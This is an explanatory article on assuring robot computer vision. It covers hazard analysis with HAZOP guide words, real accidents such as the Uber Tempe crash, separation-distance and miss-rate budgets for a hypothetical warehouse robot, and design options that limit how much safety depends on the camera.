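# Assuring computer vision in robots: requirements, testing, verification and the safety case

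## Why robot vision is hard to assure

Computer vision is the extraction of information about the world from images. Robots use it to find people, obstacles and objects. For example, a warehouse robot must detect that a worker has stepped into its aisle, a drone must find a place to land, and a factory arm must locate the next part. Most of these robots use a model trained on example images rather than hand-written rules. The vision component consists of the camera, the image processing and the model.

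Assurance means showing that such a component, and the robot around it, are safe enough to use. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) defines it as providing "justified confidence" that a system has the properties it needs. An assurance case is the structured argument, backed by evidence, that justifies this confidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety.

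### From lens to brakes

This example uses a hypothetical warehouse robot that must stop for people, and its figures are illustrative. The robot drives at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.0 m/s², so it takes 1.5 seconds to stop and travels v²/2a = 1.125 metres while braking. Its camera takes 10 images a second, so at full speed the robot moves 15 centimetres between images. About 20 times an hour, it has an encounter, meaning that a person comes close enough that the robot must react.

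A camera turns the light that reaches its sensor into a grid of numbers. A single high-definition frame, 1,920 pixels by 1,080 with three colour values each, holds 6,220,800 of them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical next steps in a self-driving car. Pre-processing evens out the light, removes sensor noise and shrinks the picture. A learned detector then draws boxes around the things in the scene and gives each box a label, such as "car" or "stop sign". *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) explains a common design, in which the detector scores many overlapping regions for the likelihood that each contains an object and keeps only the highest-scoring region in each overlapping group. If no region containing a worker scores high enough, the detector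 leaves the worker out of its output, which is called a miss. If it draws a box around an empty patch of floor, that is a false alarm.

The tracker then links detections over time. It predicts a new position for each object it is already tracking, matches new detections to those predictions, and updates each object's position and the probability that the object exists. The robot can therefore keep track of a person in the aisle even if the person goes undetected in an image or two. The planner compares the tracked positions with the intended path. If they conflict, it orders a stop and the brakes act.

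By that time the robot has moved and the camera has a different view. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) models this as a closed loop of sensor, perception, controller and physical motion. The loop matters for safety because an error can affect the images that follow it. If a robot brakes late, it takes its next image from closer to the person, who may fill the frame and look like nothing in the training data.

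### Safety functions and their grades

A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a moving robot with a person in front of it. Machine builders reduce the risk first by design, such as making the robot lighter or slower, and then by protective measures, many of which depend on the control system. These include safety functions, which are functions whose failure immediately raises the risk of injury. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a safety function as a chain from sensor through logic to actuator. In the warehouse robot, this chain runs from the lens to the brakes.

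How good the chain has to be depends on how badly it could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could still get out of the way. The machinery standard ISO 13849 turns the answers into a required performance level (PL), graded from a to e. The general standard IEC 61508 has a corresponding scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), graded from 1 to 4. Both attach a range of dangerous failures per hour to each grade:

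| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation, or about 114 years. SIL 4 is not used for machinery.

Engineers can compute failure rates for relays, valves and switches because those parts break at random and their makers publish how often. IFA separates these random hardware failures from systematic faults, which are present from the design onwards and include software errors. Developers have to avoid or control systematic faults through their development process. When a detector misses a kneeling worker, no part has broken. The detector will miss the worker again in the same image, and component data sheets contain no rate for such misses.

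The reliability of a vision system also doesn't determine whether the robot is safe. Paterson and colleagues stress this distinction, arguing that a safety claim holds only for a given system, role, environment and set of hazards. In their example, a car on a motorway correctly detects a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. If the car then stops abruptly on the main carriageway, it may cause a crash even though the detector worked. Conversely, a camera that misses one person in ten endangers nobody if a laser scanner with its own connection to the brakes stops the robot regardless, or if a fence keeps people out.

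Verification checks a product against its specification, and validation checks whether the product does its job in its intended use. IFA, following ISO 13849, uses both terms more narrowly: verification compares the achieved PL with the required one, and validation confirms that the control system meets all its functional and performance requirements. If the warehouse robot's written requirement mentions only standing adults, a detector that finds them all passes verification, but the robot fails validation if the detector misses someone kneeling to read a label.

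### The missing specification

Development of ordinary safety software begins with a written specification. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the current standard by the same insurers, this specification must state for every safety function the triggering event, the required reaction and its time limit, the operating modes in which it applies, the required PL, and when the machine may restart. Developers then refine the specification step by step into a design and finally into code, reviewing or testing each step against the previous one. This works very well for a guard door, because the door is either open or closed, the power must be off within a set number of milliseconds of its opening, and a tester can check every case.

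For a robot that stops for people, the reaction, the response time and the PL are as easy to write down as for the door, but the trigger is hard to specify. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" People grasp categories such as "person" partly through examples, and nobody has found a set of rules over pixel values that covers a child, a wheelchair user, a man carrying a large box and a worker bending behind a pallet, but excludes a coat on a hook.

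Some rules cover part of the category. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the road-vehicle counterpart of the machinery standards, suggests that because pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, a system can reject any taller "pedestrian" as a false alarm. The rule is sound, but it doesn't prevent misses, which are the errors that injure people. A requirement can also constrain the output instead of the pixels. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a detector whose boxes may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. This limit can be tested once someone has marked the pedestrian in the image, but it leaves that person to decide what counts as a pedestrian instead of defining it in the specification.

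Salay and Czarnecki think that training images cannot serve as the specification, and their reason seems right. A specification covers every input, including those nobody has thought of, whereas a training set covers only its own members and may under-represent dangerous cases, which tend to be rare. They also estimated that about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, weighted by how strongly it recommends them, cannot be applied without a specification. In June 2026, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, still listed the correctness of a computer vision pipeline among the things for which specification languages have yet to be developed. DGUV notes that the software clause of the 2023 machinery standard contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

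### What else stands in the way

The guard door has two input states, but the number of possible camera images has nearly 15 million digits if each of the 6,220,800 numbers in a frame can take 256 values. Almost all of these images are noise that no camera will ever record, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test. Six features of a warehouse scene (posture, clothing, distance, lighting, background, and how much of the person a shelf hides), with only ten settings each, make a million combinations. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, concludes that validating the complete operating domain is impossible. Testers therefore have to use a sample and argue that it was good enough.

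Errors also come in runs, so a robot taking 10 images a second does not get 10 independent chances a second to find the worker. If a dark jacket against a dark shelf defeats the detector in one image, it is likely to do so in the next, which shows the same jacket and shelf. Motro and Ghosh describe a case from a public driving data set in which the detector lost a car for three time steps and then found it again. If a tracker starts with a probability of 0.999 that the car exists and treats misses as independent, each with a 5% chance, three misses reduce that probability to 0.11. If the tracker instead allows for misses that persist, the probability falls only to 0.875.

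Long runs of missed detections cause collisions. In a scenario in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracker drops a stopped car after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and occurred 5% of the time, the probability of fourteen in a row would be negligible, at about 6 in 10¹⁹. But *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a detector that missed a car ahead in its own lane for 38 frames. At the warehouse robot's frame rate, fourteen images take 1.4 seconds. The robot travels 2.1 metres in that time, nearly twice its braking distance.

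How much an error matters depends on what the robot is doing at the time. *The missing link* (2021) counts only hazardous misses in its safety argument, because missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing the same vehicle far away may be benign. The severity also depends on how the robot can avoid a collision. The 38-frame miss got the worst score the metric allows, 10 m/s², when measured by the braking needed to avoid the car, but it was mild when measured by the steering needed, since a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough. A warehouse robot in a narrow aisle has no room to steer around an obstacle. Most benchmarks report the percentage of people that a detector finds, which does not account for distance or for the braking or steering needed to avoid a collision.

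A robot's surroundings also change. Robot builders deal with this by stating the conditions in which the robot is meant to work: places, light, weather, people and speeds. Standards call this the operational design domain. Mitra and colleagues describe a study of automated aircraft landing that used analysis to find the ranges of ambient light and sun angle within which the landing was safe. Conditions can still change after the domain is set. A warehouse may change its lamps or give workers dark winter jackets, so that the images no longer resemble those on which the developers built and tested the model. This is called distribution shift. Farrell and colleagues warn that such changes can invalidate earlier verification and validation results, even when the robot itself is unchanged.

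An inspector also can't read the model to find out what it will do. In ordinary code, a reviewer can see that a line compares the distance with the wrong threshold. A neural network may have billions of parameters, and none of them individually stands for "leg" or "too close" in a way that a reviewer could check. Salay and Czarnecki calculated that this opacity alone, even with a full specification, rules out about three quarters of the recommended verification methods. It barely affects testing, which partly explains why so much of the effort on robot vision goes into tests.

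Finally, developers replace models, and a new model that makes fewer errors overall can still fail where the old one succeeded. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of test images that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. If an update cuts the errors on 10,000 images from 200 to 100, and 60 of the remaining 100 are new, the negative flip rate is 0.6%. Those 60 may include images of the kneeling worker whom the old model found every time. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that in image classification such flips are most likely when the new model has to learn additional categories. Teaching the warehouse robot to recognise pallet trucks could therefore make it miss some people it used to detect, and the old model's test results would not reveal this.

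### When no vision output is left to check

The discussion so far assumes that the vision system produces an intermediate output, such as "person at three metres", that a tester can compare with the truth. A vision-language-action model has no such output, because a single network takes in images and an instruction such as "bring the blue box" and outputs movements directly. Some self-driving systems have a similar design. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) notes that several of them skip the intermediate perception steps altogether, while others learn object detection as an auxiliary task. The bounding boxes from this task help with diagnosis, but a correct box around a person doesn't prove that the movement output depends on it.

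Without that statement, testers cannot count missed detections. If the robot fails to stop, the network may have failed to register the person, misread the instruction or picked a bad movement, and an outside observer cannot tell which. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, adds that one perception failure can cascade through a long sequence of actions. The typical model also has no representation of what its actions will lead to and no means of declining to act. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) attributes these limitations to such models in general, but *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a system that estimates its own confidence and can pause or ask for help. For driving systems of this type, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds formal verification much less developed than benchmark testing.

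Testers can still judge the robot's behaviour, such as whether the warehouse robot stopped in time, whatever its design. This is one reason to count encounters rather than images. Designers can also prevent the large model from choosing the final action. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) let the large model pass only a short, bounded summary to a second network, which is small enough for existing proof tools. The second network also receives direct measurements, such as laser distances, and chooses the final action. They then look for the sensor readings at which the small network acts safely whatever the summary contains, because at those readings a hallucination in the large model cannot produce an unsafe movement. The approach works for requirements that such measurements can express, like avoiding collisions. A laser distance doesn't distinguish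 a person from a shelf, so a rule that the robot must keep further from people than from shelves would still depend on the camera.

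## From possible harm to a testable requirement

Safety analysis of a robot's vision starts from the harm and works back to the camera. For the warehouse robot, the main harm is a collision with a person. An analyst looks for every way a wrong output from the vision component could cause one, then writes down how good the output has to be. The analyst does both before anyone collects test images, because the results determine which images are worth collecting.

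### How a vision error reaches a person

Seven kinds of error cover most of what can go wrong between the lens and the planner:

| Error | Example in the warehouse | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The detector leaves out a kneeling worker | The robot doesn't brake |
| False alarm | The detector reports a coat on a hook as a person | The robot stops abruptly, and its load slides off or a truck behind runs into it |
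| Wrong place | A worker 4 metres away appears at 6 metres | The robot brakes too late |
| Wrong class | A worker bending over a trolley appears as a trolley | The planner expects the object to stay still and passes close by |
| Too late | The report arrives after an extra second | The robot has driven another 1.5 metres |
| Flickering | A walking worker appears in some images and not in others | The tracker keeps starting afresh and never predicts that the worker will cross |
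| Frozen image | The camera keeps sending an old picture of an empty aisle | The robot drives on without seeing who has stepped in |

Detector tests don't reveal a frozen image, because the detector correctly reports that the picture shows an empty aisle. False alarms can also lead to harm if people weaken the safety function to avoid them. Uber's engineers worried about needless emergency braking, so they built a one-second delay into the test car that later killed a pedestrian.

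The planner can't catch these errors by itself. In *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, Molloy and McDermid (2022) point out that the planner has to treat the perceived scene as true because it has nothing else to compare it with. A correct planner can therefore behave dangerously. They call a picture of the world that differs significantly from the real one a "hazardous internal system state". The difference has to be significant because any picture the robot forms is slightly old and slightly imprecise, so a requirement has to state how much error the robot can tolerate.

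### Searching with guide words

After listing the types of error, the analyst still needs to work out when they will occur. Many teams do this with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a method that chemical engineers developed in the 1970s for process plants. The team combines each flow in the plant, such as coolant in a pipe, with guide words like "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". For each combination, such as "no coolant", the team asks what could cause it and what would follow. The guide words make the team consider cases it would otherwise skip.

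Software engineers later made a reduced version of the method, called SHARD, for data flowing between programs. It is still used for robots. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses the guide word "value" for both misinterpreted sensor data and excessive force. Molloy and McDermid of the University of York think that SHARD assumes simple data, such as single numbers, and that camera images are too rich for it. They instead reinterpreted the original method's guide words for perception. "No" means that the system fails to identify something relevant, "as well as" that it reports something that isn't there, and "other than" that it assigns the wrong class. "Reverse" covers a change of sign, such as when a pedestrian walking towards the vehicle appears to be walking away. The other guide words are "more", "less", "part of", "early", "late" and "intermittent", which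 they added after studying real malfunctions.

Several of these guide words overlap, as the paper acknowledges, and none is specific to a frozen image. An analyst could classify it as "late", but adding "stale" to the list would be safer.

The York method examines one scenario at a time, with a stated environment, goal and sequence of actions. For each guide word, the team records the deviation, its causes, its consequences and any safety requirement that follows. Three rows for the warehouse robot might look like this:

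| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Derived requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The detector doesn't report a worker kneeling behind a pallet | The pallet hides the worker's legs, and few training images show this | The robot drives into the worker | Detect kneeling and partly hidden people at the full stopping distance |
| Late | The detector reports a worker only at 2 metres | Low sun through the loading door overexposes part of the image | The robot starts to brake too close | Detect people at the full distance with the sun in view, or slow down when part of the image is overexposed |
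| Intermittent | A walking worker drops out of some images | The lamps flicker out of step with the camera's exposure | The tracker loses the worker's path | Match the exposure to the lamps, and keep a track alive through missed images |

Some deviations are harmless. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla that displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck, which was unlikely to matter because the shape would disappear as the car drove on. Another Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light, which could be dangerous if the car slowed down in front of drivers who had no reason to expect it.

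A team needn't rely on its imagination alone to find the causes in such a table. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies guide words to the whole path that light takes into a vision system. It divides this path into seven parts: the light sources, the medium such as air or fog, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. These parts have 52 parameters, such as the intensity of a lamp or the texture of an object. Combining each parameter with 17 guide words gave 884 combinations, and at least three people worked through every part. After a year, the list had 947 meaningful entries. Zendel's later dissertation, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, reports over 1,000.

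The low sun and the flickering lamps in the warehouse table are adapted from entries in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, an annotated copy of the list. One entry describes a light source in view that overexposes part of the image. Another describes an exposure time that is not synchronized with the light, so brightness varies between images.

Zendel and colleagues also tested whether their entries matter in practice. Experts picked out the 289 that applied to stereo vision, which computes distance from pairs of images, and looked for them in three popular test collections. The collections contained 34, 57 and 76 of them, so the best covered only about a quarter. The experts then marked the affected areas in the images. Six stereo algorithms all made more errors in the marked areas than in the images as a whole, by factors of 1.05 to 2.23 depending on the algorithm and the collection. This supports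 using the list as a guide to difficult images, although the experiment tested algorithms that measure distance, not learned detectors of people.

Neither method can show that a team has thought of everything. Guiochet (2016) warns in *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* that the results depend heavily on the analysts and on how they set the boundary of the study, and that the number of combinations grows very quickly if they go into too much detail. In response to the criticism that their method finds only obvious problems, Molloy and McDermid point out that cars already on the road have such problems.

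### Triggering conditions

In the kneeling-worker row, no component has failed. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers this kind of danger under the term "safety of the intended functionality". It distinguishes a weakness in the system from the triggering condition that exposes it, which is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour.

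The warehouse robot's detector might have a weakness in detecting dark silhouettes. Low sun behind a worker is then a triggering condition. The weakness does no harm on a cloudy day, when the same detector finds the same worker. Low sun would not matter to a detector that handles silhouettes well.

The distinction gives engineers two ways to reduce the risk. They can improve the detector, for example with more training images of backlit people, or they can remove the condition by hanging a curtain over the loading door. They can also replace a vague worry about bad light with a test in which people stand in front of the open door at the time of day when the sun is lowest. The standard also calls for developers to search for conditions they don't yet know about, since an analysis can list only those someone has thought of.

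### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the system had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
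|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
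| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected the woman early and tracked her until the crash, but its predictions failed because of how it used the classifications. To predict where an object would go, the software combined the usual goal of that type of object with the object's previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, it stopped using the previous positions. Her classification changed repeatedly, so the software kept discarding the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. It treated her as standing still or, once a classification had lasted a moment, as moving along the lane like traffic, and it never predicted that she would cross.

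Molloy and McDermid use the crash to illustrate both "intermittent" and "late". They write that the car identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact, but according to the NTSB's table, it never did and last classified her as a bicycle.

The NTSB's speeds and distances show how much the delay increased the braking needed. When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was about 108 metres away, and steady braking at about 1.8 m/s² would have stopped it in time. When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have taken about 8.4 m/s², above the software's limit of 7 m/s². The software first suppressed braking for one second, a delay meant to guard against false alarms. Then, because it could no longer avoid the collision within its limit, it only began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert. Its designers relied on the human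 operator for such emergencies, and she had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone.

Radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, produced the classifications in the table, so this was not a camera failure. The same fault could occur downstream of any detector whose labels keep changing. A test that checked only whether the system detected something at the woman's position would have recorded a success almost throughout. The missing requirement was for the step after detection, where the tracker must keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber changed the tracker to do this after the crash.

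### The deaths in Goseong

In November 2023, a robot at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea, pressed a man against a conveyor belt and killed him. He worked for a company that installs such robots and had come to check that this one was working properly. The Korea Times (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot appeared to have identified him as a box of peppers.

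Police officials gave a different account the next day. *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (CBS News, 2023) quotes the head of investigations at the local police station as saying that the robot was a machine that picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, not an advanced one with artificial intelligence. Another official said that its sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security footage showed the man near the robot holding a box. The official said the box had probably set the robot off, and rejected the idea that the robot had confused a human with a box. The police were still investigating possible technical defects and human error, and neither news report identifies the type of sensor.

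If that account is right, the sensors correctly detected a box, but the robot apparently had no function to stop it when a person was holding the box. Better box detection would not have saved the man. A HAZOP might have identified this case under the guide word "as well as", because a person was present as well as a box.

A second death in the same county occurred in September 2026, when a robot's arm crushed a food factory worker against the floor as he inspected the machine from underneath. According to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun (2026), a colleague who had come out first appears to have restarted the robot, believing the man was out too. The warehouse robot therefore needs another requirement: it must not start while anyone is within reach, including someone too close or too low for the camera to see.

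### How far away the robot must see a person

The analysis so far calls for detection at "the full stopping distance". ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share their workspace with people, gives a formula for it. It was written for robot arms, but the reasoning applies to anything that moves. The protective separation distance is

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

and for the warehouse robot, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the terms are:

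| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × (0.5 s + 1.5 s) | 3.2 |
| S_r | How far the robot drives before it starts to brake | 1.5 m/s × 0.5 s | 0.75 |
| S_s | How far the robot travels while braking | v²/2a | 1.125 |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | set to zero here | 0 |
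| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | | 0.2 |
| S | Total | | about 5.3 |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total, and the robot's braking distance of 1.125 metres for only about a fifth. The total is based on people walking, and someone running towards the robot at 2.5 m/s would add another 1.8 metres. It is also shorter than a real calculation would give, because C is set to zero here, whereas an engineer would have to justify a value that allows for outstretched arms.

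In the formula, every extra 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.31 metres, because the person and the robot approach each other at a combined 3.1 m/s. At 10 images a second, each additional image therefore adds 0.31 metres. If a designer suppresses false alarms by waiting until three images in a row show a person, the two additional images add 0.62 metres. A run of fourteen missed images would add 4.3 metres and bring the total to 9.6 metres.

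The vision component now has three requirements that a tester can check by measuring distance and time. It must report a person who is 5.3 metres away, its share of the position error must fit within the 0.2 metres, and its processing and everything else that happens before the brakes act must together fit within the 0.5 seconds. *Assuring the safety of machine learning for pedestrian detection at crossings* (2020), by Gauerhof and colleagues, took a similar step for cars. It started from the rule that a car must stop if a pedestrian is crossing, and derived the requirement that the detector place pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position, as *The missing link* recounts. Such a limit can also serve as a perception contract for mathematical proofs if it is written as a relation between the true and estimated values.

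### How rarely the robot may miss someone

No detector meets these requirements every time, so the analyst also has to set a rate. Suppose that the robot's stopping function needs performance level d, which allows fewer than 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour. The robot has 20 encounters an hour, so the miss budget is

10⁻⁶ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter,

or one failure in 20 million encounters. Whether anyone can demonstrate so low a rate by testing is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.

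Even this figure is lenient, because it gives the whole allowance to the vision component. The brakes, controller and wiring can also fail, and each needs a share. The analyst also cannot increase the allowance by arguing that most people would jump aside, because the choice of performance level already accounts for the chance of getting out of the way.

The budget also goes beyond the strict meaning of the standard, because a detector's misses are systematic faults, not random breakdowns. A miss rate per encounter is therefore meaningful only for a stated mix of encounters, such as the proportions of people standing, kneeling and in poor light. If the warehouse moves its lowest labels to floor level and more workers kneel, the rate rises even though the detector is the same.

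Converting the budget into a limit for single images is harder still. Suppose that the robot fails to stop in time only if it misses a person in five consecutive images. If the misses were independent, the detector could miss the person in 3.5% of images and still meet the budget, since 0.035⁵ is about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If a miss in one image always meant a miss in the next four, the limit for single images would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ itself. The correct limit lies somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of about 700,000. A requirement such as "the detector shall find 99% of people" is therefore of little use for judging safety until someone has measured how misses cluster, so it is better to set the limit per encounter.

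### Which misses to count

Developers usually compare detectors by average precision. A detector gives each box a score, and the developer sets the threshold score that a box needs to count as a detection. A lower threshold finds more people but raises more false alarms. Precision is the share of detections that are real people, and recall is the share of real people that the detector finds. Average precision summarises the trade-off between precision and recall over all thresholds in a single number.

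That number is suitable for ranking detectors in a competition, but the robot runs at one threshold, and its safety depends on which people the detector misses there. Take a test set with 1,000 people, of whom 100 are within 5.3 metres. Detector A misses 50 people, all further away. Detector B misses 30, all within 5.3 metres. B has the better recall, 97% against 95%, but it misses 30% of the people for whom the robot must brake. Average precision is calculated from the same counts, so it also ignores which people were missed. It also treats thirty misses of thirty different people, each lasting one image, the same as thirty consecutive misses of one person, although only the second case is likely to end in a collision.

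Planner-centred metrics measure a perception error by how much it changes the robot's plan. In *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020), Philion, Kar and Fidler run a car's planner twice on the same scene, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output. Each run produces a probability distribution over where the car will go next. The metric is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ. Missing a parked car three streets away leaves the plan unchanged and gives a score close to zero, while missing a pedestrian in front of the car changes the plan and gives a large score.

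This metric comes much closer to measuring what matters, but a changed plan isn't always dangerous. A false alarm that makes the car wait and a miss that makes it drive on can both produce large scores. The score also depends on the planner. If the planner gives too little weight to people at the roadside, failing to detect them barely changes the plan, so the score doesn't reflect the error. Measuring errors by the braking they require, as described in the previous section, avoids part of this problem.

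### From crash rate to detector

Better metrics still don't establish what score is good enough. *The missing link*, by Salay and colleagues, is named after this gap. It quotes two sample claims that an earlier safety case template does not connect: one limits a vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles, and the other states that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images that contain them.

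Their own method starts from a hazardous misperception pattern: a driving scenario, together with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. The risk from each pattern is at most the product of three numbers:

- how often the scenario occurs;
- how likely the sequence of errors is in that scenario;
- how likely a crash is once both have happened.

The total for all the patterns, plus an allowance for any that nobody has identified, gives a limit on crashes caused by perception. Only the second number depends directly on the detector, so developers who retrain it can keep the rest of the calculation.

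Salay and colleagues analyse a 40 km/h approach to the stopped car from the previous section, where 14 misses lead to a crash. Using physics and simulation, they found that once the tracker has dropped the car, the shortest dangerous interruption of braking lasts 0.48 seconds, or five frames at ten frames a second. The approach lasts at most 55 frames, so they calculate the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames.

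The miss rate was estimated by testing a lidar detector only on frames with a car directly ahead and counting only misses of that car. The detector missed the car in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames of crowded scenes. To allow for sampling error, the calculation used the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for each rate, 6.7% and 11.0%. With those rates, the probability of a dangerous sequence is about 1 in 87,000 for an ordinary approach and 1 in 490 for a crowded one. Weighting these by how often each kind of scene occurs gives an overall probability of about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

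The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but they contribute almost 90% of that total because 67 frames are too few to rule out a much higher miss rate. The developers should therefore collect more crowded scenes before they try to improve the detector.

A requirement needs to state its unit, because a probability that is small per frame can be too high per hour. The final figure in the example is 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that makes about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one in roughly 125 hours of driving. This is an upper limit based on cautious assumptions, such as a stopped car at every intersection, but it is far above any rate allowed for a safety function.

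The calculation's weakest assumption, that misses are independent, instead understates the risk. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones, where a detector that misses the car once will probably miss it every time. If one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind that the detector never recognises, that alone would make the risk per approach ten times as high as their total.

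The same method works for the warehouse robot, with encounters in place of approaches, divided by triggering condition. Suppose that one encounter in 20 involves a kneeling or partly hidden worker. If the robot fails in one in 100 million ordinary encounters, its failure rate in the difficult ones can be up to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷ before the overall rate exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁸. The tester then checks each set of encounters against its own limit, so that good results with standing workers can't mask bad results with kneeling ones.

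### Requiring what a human can see

All of these limits depend on agreement about when a person is visible. That means agreeing on how little of a worker can show above a pallet, and how dark the aisle can be, before a miss no longer counts against the detector. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), Hu, Marsso and colleagues propose using human performance as the standard. If a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's decision either.

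Hu and colleagues used human performance to set requirements that a computer can check. About 2,000 participants recognised objects in images that the researchers had altered in eight ways and to varying degrees. The results show how strong each alteration can be before people start to make mistakes. Within that range, either the model's accuracy must not fall or its answers must stay the same as for the original images. Testers can check the second requirement without knowing the correct answers. The researchers applied the requirements to 13 image classifiers and found reliability gaps that other methods had not detected.

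The proposal partly makes up for the missing definition of a person, because it replaces a rule about pixels with a measurement of what people recognise. It has several weaknesses for the warehouse robot. The participants and the models named the object in a picture, which is easier than finding a worker in a cluttered aisle. Altering an existing picture can imitate poor light, but it doesn't change a worker's posture from standing to kneeling. A model whose answers stay the same when a picture is altered may also be consistently wrong. The requirement sets no failure rate per encounter, so it can supplement the miss budget but can't replace it.

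The most serious weakness is that people overlook things too. If a worker in a dark jacket stands in an unlit aisle where a human driver would see nobody, the detector may miss the worker and still meet the requirement, but the robot will hit them. The same goes for a worker who steps out from behind a rack. If they appear 2 metres ahead, no detector can provide the 5.3 metres that the robot needs at full speed. The requirement then has to limit the robot's speed. By the same formula, the robot would have to pass the end of the rack at no more than about 0.43 m/s.

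## Deciding how much safety may rest on the camera

The warehouse robot's limit of one failure in 20 million encounters applies to its stopping function. A learned detector can perform all, part or none of that function. The designer's choice determines how good the detector must be and what the builder must prove about it. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, distinguishes between AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that keeps AI-controlled equipment safe.

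### From productivity aid to safety function

In the most cautious design, the detector only makes the robot more productive. A laser scanner near the floor monitors a protective field that reaches 5.3 metres ahead, and the robot stops when anything enters the field. The camera helps to avoid such stops, for example by detecting a worker 10 metres away so that the planner can choose another aisle. If the detector misses the worker, the scanner still stops the robot, so nobody has to show how often the detector misses people.

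Conventional scanners are good enough for this job. DirectIndustry, an online product catalogue, lists one with a PL d rating, a range of 6.25 metres and 9 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. That failure rate is 9% of the robot's allowance of 10⁻⁶ per hour.

But most mobile robots use scanners that cover only one horizontal plane, as New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* explains, so an arm reaching out above that plane can go undetected. A scanner also can't tell a worker from a pallet, so it stops the robot at 5.3 metres for both. About 2.1 metres would be enough for a pallet, because a pallet doesn't walk towards the robot.

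A designer may therefore want the detector to shrink the protective field whenever it reports a pallet, so that the robot stops less often. This makes the camera part of the safety function, and its errors then count against the limit. For example, if the detector mistakes a worker bending over a trolley for part of the trolley, the field shrinks when the worker most needs it.

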